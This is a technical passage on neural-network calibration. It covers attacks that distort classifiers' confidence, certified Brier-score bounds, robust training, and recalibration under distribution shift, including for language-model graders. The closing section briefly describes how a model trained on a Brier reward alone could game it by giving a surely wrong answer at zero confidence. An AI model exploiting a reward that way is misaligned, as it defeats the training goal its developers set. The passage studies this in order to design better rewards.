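Obadinma and colleagues also derived the highest ECE that such an attack can produce. With $K$ classes, the confidence of a right prediction can fall at most to $1/K$, a gap of $1 - 1/K$, and the confidence of a wrong one can rise to 1, a gap of 1. At accuracy $a$, the weighted average of these gaps is

$$a\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-a) = 1 - \frac{a}{K}.$$

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the limit is 0.991, so the measured attack stayed well below it.

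### An attack that lowers ECE

When Obadinma and colleagues raised the Vision Transformer's confidence on every CIFAR-100 image, its ECE fell from 0.064 to 0.043. The model had been underconfident, and the attack raised its average confidence from 88.2% to 97.4%, closer to its accuracy. The model's ECE also fell on the other two datasets, photographs of everyday objects and of traffic signs.

Suppose a model makes 90 right predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and 10 wrong ones at 0.5, and an attack raises all 100 to 0.95. ECE falls from 0.14 to 0.05, so a monitor that tracks accuracy and ECE would show an improvement. The Brier score rises from 0.034 to 0.0925, because the user can no longer tell which ten predictions were doubtful. If the right predictions had started at only 0.6, the Brier score would have improved too, from 0.169 to 0.0925, because the gain on the right predictions would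 have outweighed the loss on the wrong ones.

Software that detects adversarial inputs may not fill this gap. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on attacks against their ResNet-50 and measured how often each ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, where 50% is chance. Against an ordinary attack on the predicted class of CIFAR-100 images, the detectors scored 90%, 100% and 100%. When the same method was used to raise or lower the network's confidence, they scored 55%, 89% and 72%. On traffic signs, however, the best detector still scored 99% against an attacker who knew the network.

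An attack that leaves one model's accuracy unchanged can lower another's. Obadinma and colleagues lowered the confidence of a Vision Transformer without changing its predictions, then gave the same images to an ensemble of that model and a ResNet-50. When the attacker knew the Vision Transformer, the ensemble's average confidence fell from 92% to 64%, but it remained fairly well calibrated, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov error of only 0.014. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed that error, so many of the ensemble's predictions must have changed, lowering its accuracy to about 64% as well.

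### A guaranteed limit on the Brier score

Testing an attack shows only that a certain amount of damage is possible, and a better attack might do more. Emde and colleagues therefore also calculated a limit that no attack of a given size can exceed, which they call the certified Brier score.

The method needs bounds on each confidence. Emde and colleagues obtained them by smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added to each and averages the results. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the average can't change much. Let $z$ be the smoothed confidence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $R$ the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The confidence $z'$ on the perturbed image then satisfies

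$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; z' \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $z = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.25$, the confidence stays between 0.78 and 0.96. Halving the noise to $\sigma = 0.25$ widens the range to between 0.61 and 0.99. In practice, $z$ is itself an estimate from 100,000 noisy copies, so the published bounds are slightly wider and hold with a probability of at least 99.9% per image.

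A similar calculation identifies the images whose predicted class can't change within the radius $R$. Emde and colleagues compute the certified score on those images alone, so an attack can't turn a right prediction into a wrong one. For a right prediction, the penalty $(1-z)^2$ grows as confidence falls, so the worst case is the lower bound $l_i$. For a wrong one, the penalty $z^2$ grows with confidence, so the worst case is the upper bound $u_i$. With $N$ images, the certified Brier score is

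$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\,\sum_{i \text{ right}} (1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{i \text{ wrong}} u_i^2\right].$$

Suppose a model makes eight correct predictions with confidence 0.9, bounded between 0.7 and 0.97 under attack, and two wrong ones with confidence 0.6, bounded between 0.4 and 0.8. Its Brier score without an attack is $(8 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 0.36)/10 = 0.08$. In the worst case, confidence falls to 0.7 on the correct predictions and rises to 0.8 on the wrong ones, which raises the score to $(8 \times 0.09 + 2 \times 0.64)/10 = 0.20$.

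This score covers only certified images, so it needs to be read alongside certified accuracy, the share of all images whose predictions are correct and provably stable. Otherwise, a model could do well on a few easy images even if an attacker could change its other predictions.

### Why the worst case for ECE is different

The Brier score adds up one penalty per prediction, so an attacker can maximise each penalty separately. ECE adds the signed gaps between correctness (1 or 0) and confidence within each bin before taking the absolute value, so the gaps from right and wrong predictions can cancel.

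With the same ten predictions and only two bins, split at 0.5, the confidences that maximise the Brier score are all in the upper bin. The eight right predictions contribute $8 \times 0.3 = 2.4$ and the two wrong ones $-2 \times 0.8 = -1.6$, so ECE is only 0.08. An attacker who wants a high ECE would instead put the wrong predictions just below 0.5, in the lower bin. The gaps then no longer cancel, and ECE rises to almost $(2.4 + 1.0)/10 = 0.34$, while the Brier score is about 0.12, compared with its maximum of 0.20. Real evaluations use more bins, but they also have many more predictions, so right and wrong ones often share a bin.

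Finding the highest ECE therefore means choosing both a bin and an exact confidence for each prediction. Emde and colleagues use a numerical search that chooses both at once. It found higher ECE values than computing ECE at the confidences that give the worst Brier score, although the difference disappeared at large radii. The search may miss the true maximum, so its result is an estimate with no guarantee.

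The certified Brier score guarantees an upper limit on ECE. Cancellation can only lower ECE below the average absolute gap between confidence and correctness, and that average can't exceed the square root of the average squared gap. The worst possible ECE on the certified images is therefore at most the square root of the certified Brier score. For one CIFAR-10 model, the certified score was 0.3625 at a radius of 1.0, which limits ECE to 0.60, and the search found an ECE of 0.56. For another model at a radius of 0.05, the limit was 0.29, but the search found only 0.11.

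### How the guarantee weakens with size

The next table gives results on 500 images for one ImageNet model at increasing radii. The model was trained adversarially and uses strong smoothing ($\sigma = 1$).

| Radius | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 42.8% | 38.6% | 35.8% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| Certified Brier score | 0.197 | 0.228 | 0.271 | 0.403 | 0.663 |
| Estimated worst ECE | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

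Replacing every confidence with 0.5 would give a top-label score of 0.25 whatever the attacker did. At radii of 1 and above, the model's guaranteed score is worse than 0.25.

These radii measure the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, while the earlier limits apply to each colour value separately. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2/255 gives a length of about 3.0. A certificate covering the ImageNet attack described above would therefore need roughly the largest radius in the table.

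Less smoothing gives better results at small radii, but the guarantee deteriorates faster as the radius grows. A model with $\sigma = 0.25$ had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and a certified Brier score of 0.167 at a radius of 0.05. At a radius of 0.5, its certified Brier score was 0.322, much worse than the strongly smoothed model's 0.228. It could not certify anything at a radius of 1.

Part of the increase with radius comes from the changing set of images. Certifying a prediction at a radius of 1 with $\sigma = 0.5$ requires about 98% of the noisy copies to receive the same class if only two classes compete. Any wrong prediction that passes this test is likely to have high confidence and therefore a heavy penalty. When Emde and colleagues kept the set fixed, using only CIFAR-10 images that they could certify at every radius shown, the certified Brier score worsened very little at small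 and medium radii.

### Does robust training improve calibration?

Adversarial training made the ImageNet network much harder to miscalibrate. With perturbations limited to 2/255, the highest ECE that Emde and colleagues reached was 13.54%, compared with 47.23% after ordinary training. But ECE on clean images rose from 3.70% to 9.03%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did more harm than good. The robust network's ECE on clean images was 20.69%, higher than the ordinary network's ECE under any of the four attacks. Its training covered perturbations only up to 3/255, while the attacks could use up to 8/255. This may explain the weak protection against attacks, but not the poor calibration on clean images.

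The robust networks were apparently underconfident, since the same confidence-raising attack lowered their ECE from 9.03% to 0.91% on ImageNet and from 20.69% to 11.92% on CIFAR-10. Raising the confidence of an overconfident network would increase its ECE.

Underconfidence also helps reconcile these results with more favourable ones that Emde and colleagues cite. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski et al., 2022) found that robust models were better calibrated. Training that lowers confidence helps an overconfident network, but it can also make the network underconfident, and ECE counts both errors. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin et al., 2021) found that inputs with poorly calibrated predictions are easier to attack, and used this link to improve calibration through adversarial training. The link alone doesn't guarantee such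 an improvement, because it compares inputs with one another and doesn't show how confidence changes when training makes all of them harder to attack.

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. Their figures for EfficientNet-B0 are more mixed, again with the score summed over classes:

| Attacker and limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
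|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.322 | 0.337 |
| Knows the network, 0.0005 | 0.516 | 0.429 |
| Knows the network, 0.005 | 0.815 | 0.790 |
| Sees only predicted classes, 0.05 | 0.585 | 0.686 |

The robust network did clearly better against the smallest perturbation but worse against the largest. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that standard adversarial training concentrates on perturbations large enough to cross a class boundary, whereas their attack needs smaller ones. They suggest training on attacks against confidence instead.

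### Training against attacks on calibration

Emde and colleagues tried this with a method they call adversarial calibration training. They search for perturbations that worsen either the Brier score or the estimated ECE, instead of perturbations that increase log loss as in ordinary adversarial training, and then train the network to reduce its log loss on the perturbed images. They applied the method for ten epochs to networks that had already gone through ordinary adversarial training.

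The table gives the best certified Brier score on CIFAR-10 among models within three percentage points of the highest certified accuracy.

| Training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.0870 | 0.1094 | 0.2888 | 0.3625 |
| The same, with extra fine-tuning | 0.0809 | 0.1012 | 0.2086 | 0.3189 |
| Fine-tuning against Brier attacks | 0.0810 | 0.1020 | 0.1938 | 0.3254 |
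| Fine-tuning against ECE attacks | 0.0882 | 0.1073 | 0.2094 | 0.2487 |

At a radius of 1.0, fine-tuning against ECE attacks lowered the certified score from 0.3625 to 0.2487. Additional ordinary adversarial training alone lowered it to 0.3189, which would account for nearly 40% of the improvement. At a radius of 0.5, the additional training would account for over 80% of the best improvement, and at smaller radii fine-tuning against ECE attacks offered no advantage.

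The second row is also the fairer baseline because Emde and colleagues fine-tuned 16 versions of each starting network and reported the best result, which favours any fine-tuned model over the original. Although 0.2487 is a large improvement, it is barely better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would guarantee.

Fine-tuning against ECE attacks also lowered the certified Brier score at a radius of 1.0 on three other datasets, from 0.279 to 0.215 on FashionMNIST, from 0.416 to 0.261 on SVHN and from 0.437 to 0.320 on CIFAR-100. These comparisons used 500 test images each and did not include a model given extra standard fine-tuning, so it is less certain that the new objective itself caused the improvement. On ImageNet, the best version lowered the score only slightly, from 0.458 to 0.435 at a radius of 1.0 and from 0.497 to 0.479 at a radius of 2.0.

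Emde and colleagues found that, across all their CIFAR-10 models, higher certified accuracy was associated with better certified calibration at small radii but worse certified calibration at large radii. They suggest that a large gap between the top two classes makes a prediction harder to change but can also make the network overconfident.

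## Can calibration under shift be repaired?

A few labelled cases from the new data can repair much of the miscalibration. Without labels, a repair depends on an assumption about how the new data differ from the old, and a wrong assumption can make the forecasts far worse.

| Remedy | Terms it can change | What it needs from the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling fitted to old data | Calibration | Nothing |
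| Deep ensemble | Calibration and refinement | Nothing |
| Stopping training at the lowest refinement error | Calibration and refinement | Nothing |
| Recalibration on reweighted old cases | Calibration | Unlabelled inputs |
| Re-estimating the class proportions | Calibration | Unlabelled inputs |
| Recalibration on new cases | Calibration | Labels |

Recalibration preserves refinement only if it maps different forecasts to different values. Brier scores in this section are for yes-or-no events and are half of Brier's original sum.

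### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017, divides the logits by the number $T$ that minimises log loss on held-out labelled cases. It doesn't change accuracy. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the log loss is convex in $1/T$, so its slope crosses zero only once and bisection finds the best value quickly.

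With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 4 gives a confidence of 98%. If accuracy on clean images is 88%, a temperature of 2 corrects the confidence, because it reduces the difference to 2, which gives 88%. If corruption lowers accuracy to 62% and the original difference stays at 4, the right temperature is 8, because it reduces the difference to 0.5, which gives 62%.

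| Temperature | Confidence | Calibration term, clean (88% accurate) | Calibration term, corrupted (62% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 98% | 0.010 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 62% | 0.067 | 0 |

The temperature fitted to clean images removes about half of the calibration term on the corrupted ones. Calibration was similarly only partly repaired in the 2019 results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

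A temperature of 2 would be right for both sets if the difference between the logits fell to 1 on the corrupted images. A fixed temperature works under shift only if the logits shrink in proportion to the log-odds of being right. If a network is underconfident on clean data, the temperature fitted to that data is below 1, so it raises confidence everywhere, including on corrupted images where confidence may already be high enough.

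### What averaging several networks does

Let the $M$ members of a deep ensemble forecast $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for an event with outcome $y$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average forecast. Each member's error is $p_m - y = (p_m - \bar{p}) + (\bar{p} - y)$. Squaring this and averaging over the members removes the cross term, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging gives

$$(\bar{p} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_m - \bar{p})^2.$$

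The squared error of an ensemble's average forecast equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two members forecast 0.9 and 0.5 for an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Each forecast is 0.2 away from the mean of 0.7, so the variance is 0.04 and the ensemble's squared error is $0.13 - 0.04 = 0.09$.

This identity holds for every case, so an ensemble's Brier score can't be worse than the average score of its members on any test set, shifted or not. It can be worse than the best member's score, which is 0.01 in the example. The spread doesn't depend on the outcome, so one can calculate the ensemble's exact advantage over its members' average score on new data without labels. If all the members make the same mistake with the same confidence, the advantage is zero.

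The improvement doesn't have to come from better calibration, and calibration can even get worse. Suppose an event happens half of the time, and two calibrated members each forecast either 0.8 or 0.2. Their errors are independent both when the event happens and when it doesn't. When both forecast 0.8, their average is also 0.8, but the event happens 94% of the time because two independent pieces of evidence are stronger than one.

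| Forecast | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either member alone | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Average of the two | 0.0136 | 0.1176 | 0.1312 |
| Average, rescaled with a temperature of 0.5 | 0 | 0.1176 | 0.1176 |

Averaging calibrated forecasts generally tends to produce this kind of underconfidence. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, so the average forecast's covariance with the outcome equals the average variance of the members. The variance of the average forecast is smaller than this because the members' differences partly cancel. The slope from regressing the outcome on the average forecast is the ratio of these two quantities, so it exceeds the value of 1 that calibration requires. In the example, the slope is $0.09 / 0.0612 = 1.47$, so a forecast 30 percentage points above one half corresponds to an outcome frequency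 44 points above one half.

Under shift, the individual networks are often overconfident, so averaging their predictions improves calibration by lowering confidence. Calibrating each network before averaging can make the ensemble underconfident again. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result is safer.

### Stopping at the lowest refinement error

Networks usually train for many passes over the data, called epochs, and developers often keep the version with the lowest log loss on a separate validation set. Berta and colleagues found that calibration and refinement are best at different epochs. A network that already separates its training cases well can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. This may make it overconfident on new cases while its refinement is still improving.

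Suppose the validation loss at epoch 10 has a calibration term of 0.02 and a refinement term of 0.30, and at epoch 30 these terms are 0.08 and 0.27. The usual rule keeps epoch 10 because its total loss is lower (0.32 versus 0.35). But if recalibration then removes the whole calibration term, epoch 30 would have been the better choice, with a loss of 0.27 instead of 0.30.

Berta and colleagues therefore propose choosing the epoch by refinement and calibrating afterwards. Refinement is the loss that remains after the best possible relabelling of the forecasts. Searching over every relabelling would overfit a finite validation set, so they estimate refinement using only temperature scaling. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation set and calculate the log loss after scaling. They keep the epoch where this loss is lowest.

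The experiments used two residual networks, each trained ten times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number images. Temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping lowered the test log loss. The new stopping rule lowered it further, and did so more consistently than choosing the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The rule also helped on most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but the results for smaller or easier datasets were noisier.

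These test sets come from the same source as the training data, so the gains don't show how the rule performs under shift. Better refinement may carry over to shifted data. But the final temperature is still fitted to data from before the shift, and a model from a later, more overconfident epoch needs more correction from that temperature.

### Weighting old cases to imitate the new inputs

Under covariate shift, old labelled cases still have the right outcome frequencies for each input. They are just present in the wrong proportions. If $P_s$ is the old distribution of inputs and $P_t$ the new one, giving each old case the weight $w(x) = P_t(x)/P_s(x)$ corrects the mix:

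$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(f(x), y)] = \mathbb{E}_s[w(x)\,\ell(f(x), y)].$$

Afrin and Shihab prove that under covariate shift, the weighted average on the old data equals the ordinary average on the new data, provided that the old data cover every kind of new input. One can therefore estimate the new Brier score, or fit a recalibration to it, without new labels.

In an earlier example, a classifier forecast 0.7 for two kinds of input, and the event happened for 90% of one kind and 50% of the other. If the share of the 90% kind falls from half to a tenth, its weight is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and the other kind's is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. The weighted frequency on the old data is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.5 = 0.54$, which equals the frequency on the new data. Changing the forecast from 0.7 to 0.54 removes the calibration term of 0.0256 and leaves the grouping loss of 0.0144.

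Densities of images or texts are very hard to estimate directly, so researchers train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, an input with a predicted 90% probability of being new gets a weight of $0.9/0.1 = 9$.

Unequal weights make the old data less informative. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, estimates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative. In the example, the 100 old cases have an effective sample size of about 61. If the second classifier can separate old cases from new ones perfectly, the two sets don't overlap in the features it uses, and no weighting can make one resemble the other.

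### Re-estimating the class proportions

Under label shift, the correction depends only on the old and new class proportions. If the old share of positives was $\pi$ and the new share is $\pi'$, the correction multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

The screening model forecast 20% for most people and was calibrated in a population where half the people were ill. At the clinic, where only 10% are ill, the correction multiplies the odds by 1/9. Odds of 0.25 become 0.028, so the forecast falls from 20% to 2.7%, which is the observed frequency. The Brier score falls from 0.052 to 0.024.

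We can estimate the new share of ill people without labels. In the old data, the average forecast was 0.8 for ill people and 0.2 for healthy ones. At the new clinic, the overall average is 0.26. Under label shift, this must be a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2, so the share of ill people is $(0.26 - 0.2)/(0.8 - 0.2) = 10\%$.

In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published another method, which uses expectation-maximisation (EM). It takes the average forecast as a first estimate of the share, corrects every forecast for that share, and averages the corrected forecasts to get the next estimate. At the new clinic, the successive estimates are 26%, 15%, 11.4% and 10.4%, approaching 10%.

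Applying this correction to the wrong kind of shift can make a good forecaster much worse. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on half of all days and 20% on the other half. In a dry season, only a tenth of days get the 80% forecast. Both forecasts remain calibrated, and it rains on 26% of days. But under label shift, a fifth of days would get the 80% forecast even if it never rained, because a fifth of dry days did before. The observed tenth is lower still, so EM estimates the rain rate as zero and lowers every forecast to zero. The Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.26.

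### Testing the corrections under both shifts

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, compared such methods under both kinds of shift. Quantification here means estimating class proportions in unlabelled data. The baseline, Platt scaling, used only old data to fit a slope and an intercept to the log-odds of the forecasts.

For covariate shift, he trained three small language models to judge whether reviews were positive. The reviews came from IMDb (films), Rotten Tomatoes (short reviews by film critics) or Yelp (businesses). He tested each model on 100 samples of 250 reviews each, and the samples shifted gradually from the training collection to another one. The table shows his Brier scores averaged over the three models and the two possible target collections.

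| Method | What it assumes has changed | Trained on IMDb | Trained on Rotten Tomatoes | Trained on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Nothing | 0.143 | 0.171 | 0.125 |
| TransCal | Inputs | 0.149 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| CPCS | Inputs | 0.160 | 0.195 | 0.131 |
| LasCal | Class proportions | 0.150 | 0.176 | 0.151 |
| DMCal | Class proportions | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.133 |
| EM | Class proportions | 0.161 | 0.481 | 0.136 |

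TransCal and CPCS both use density-ratio weights, but only TransCal beat Platt scaling, and only for models trained on Yelp. Moreo argues that the shift was largest for these models because the topic changes from businesses to films. The differences between the methods are small.

EM did badly on models trained on Rotten Tomatoes. For one of them, BERT, EM's Brier score on the samples that moved towards IMDb was 0.508, compared with 0.197 for Platt scaling. Every collection was half positive, so the class proportions never changed and EM should have made no correction. On balanced data, a forecaster that assigns everything to one class with certainty also scores about 0.5.

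The ranking changed under label shift. Moreo used ten tabular datasets and four classifier types, with test samples whose share of positives ranged from 0 to 100%. Among 16 methods, DMCal had the best average rank on the Brier score (4.40), and EM was close (4.97). LasCal averaged 8.99, TransCal 9.83 and Platt scaling 10.22. For a small neural network on the Semeion dataset, EM had a Brier score of 0.023, against 0.063 for Platt scaling.

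DMCal, Moreo's own method, takes the histograms of old forecasts for positives and negatives, finds the mixture of the two that best matches the histogram of new forecasts, and uses that mixture to calculate the corrected probability for each bin. He calls it versatile because its calibration error was also reasonable under covariate shift, but its Brier scores were worse than Platt scaling's in all three columns of the table.

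EM also needs forecasts that are calibrated for the old data. Adding a form of temperature scaling fitted to the old data improved its average rank to 4.61. First applying LasCal, which is designed to calibrate forecasts for the new data, worsened the rank to 8.79.

Unlabelled data can't always show which correction to use. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical populations in which every case has the same input. The event has a probability of 25% in one population and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only the inputs must give the same forecast in both, so in at least one of them the forecast is wrong by at least 25 percentage points and the Brier calibration term is at least 0.0625.

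### Recalibrating language models that grade answers

Afrin and Shihab tested several remedies on their eight language-model graders, which had 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. The graders assessed answers from eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. For every grader and every ordered pair of domains, the researchers fitted a recalibration to 24 answers from the first domain and tested it on 24 from the second, which gave 448 transfers.

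The table adds the published average changes to the graders' unadjusted Brier score of 0.414.

| Method | Labelled answers used for fitting | Brier score after | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | Pooled from all other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with density-ratio weights | 24 from one other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
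| Platt scaling, then EM | 24 from one other domain | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | 0.278 | 12% |

Temperature scaling probably transferred better than Platt scaling because it can't carry over the old domain's success rate. A forecast of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. Platt scaling also fits an intercept, and in about a fifth of the fits its slope fell almost to zero, so every answer got nearly the same probability. If that probability is 0.9 and only 30% of answers in the new domain are correct, the Brier score is $0.6^2 + 0.21 = 0.57$.

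Sixteen new labels gave the best Brier score, but at 0.243 it is hardly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. Moving extreme probabilities towards 50% could have produced most of the improvement.

New labels were more useful with stronger graders. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the unadjusted score was 0.299. Platt scaling fitted to another domain raised it to 0.317, while 16 labels from the new domain lowered it to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding scores were 0.232, 0.284 and 0.180, though this is only one model.

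Weighting made no difference because the second classifier could tell the domains apart almost perfectly from the question text. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, the weights were nearly equal, with an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. To check their implementation, they also built artificial shifts from the graders' real scores. "Exact correction" in the table uses the true weights or class proportions.

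| What changed | Platt scaling alone | Estimated correction | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, in a case designed to need weighting | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Inputs, mildly | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Class proportions | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Relation between score and correctness | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

Each correction helped when its assumption held and the shift was large enough to matter. No correction helped when the meaning of the scores changed. The real transfers fitted neither assumption well enough for the corrections to work.

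A drop in accuracy is a poor indicator of whether an old recalibration still works. Suppose half of the scores are 25% and half are 75%, and both are calibrated. If, after a shift, the answers scored 25% are right 75% of the time and those scored 75% are right 25% of the time, overall accuracy remains at 50%, but every score is off by 50 points. In the 448 transfers, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. Measuring the gap also requires labels from the new domain, which would be more useful for fitting a temperature.

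Better probabilities didn't guarantee better decisions either. In one test, the system accepted an answer if the grader's score was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained for a fixed penalty. Platt scaling fitted to the other domains pushed many scores below 0.5. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

### Agreement as a substitute for labels

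In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) replace correctness labels with agreement between two answers. They ask a language model each calibration question twice and record whether the answers match. A simple model then learns to predict agreement from the language model's internal state at the end of its first answer. Isotonic regression, fitted to other questions, converts this prediction into a confidence score. In use, the system needs only one answer per question.

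A single match or mismatch is a very noisy measure of how consistently a model would repeat its answer. But it is right on average, so pooling the results from many questions gives a usable estimate without asking each one dozens of times.

Zollo and colleagues tested whether the confidence remains reliable when the language, mathematics dataset or question-answering dataset changes. The table gives average Brier scores.

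| Source of confidence | New language | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.169 | 0.127 | 0.315 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated on agreement | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.257 |
| Learned score, recalibrated on agreement | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.244 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.184 |

Token probabilities are the model's own probabilities for the words it writes, averaged over the response. The learned score clearly beat them in new languages and on new question-answering datasets, though its result of 0.244 on those datasets is again close to the 0.25 of a constant forecast. On mathematics, it was no better in practice, and recalibrating the token probabilities made them worse. Asking the model for 100 further answers worked best everywhere but took much more computation.

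The method assumes that agreement tracks correctness. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, a perfect prediction of agreement overstates its accuracy by 30 percentage points. Zollo and colleagues prove that their recalibration approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows. The proof doesn't cover correctness, and it no longer applies once the questions come from a different distribution.

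### Rewarding calibrated confidence during training

Developers can also reward a language model for calibrated confidence during training. Zollo and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) as work of this kind. The Brier score alone would be a poor reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

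Adding a point for a correct answer solves this problem. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, let $c$ be the stated confidence and $q$ the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[y - (c - y)^2] = q - (c-q)^2 - q(1-q) = q^2 - (c-q)^2.$$

For any given answer, the best confidence is $c = q$, which earns $q^2$. Since $q^2$ grows with $q$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Training can therefore improve calibration and accuracy together. But the reward covers only the training questions, and a model that is well calibrated on those may still be overconfident on unfamiliar ones.
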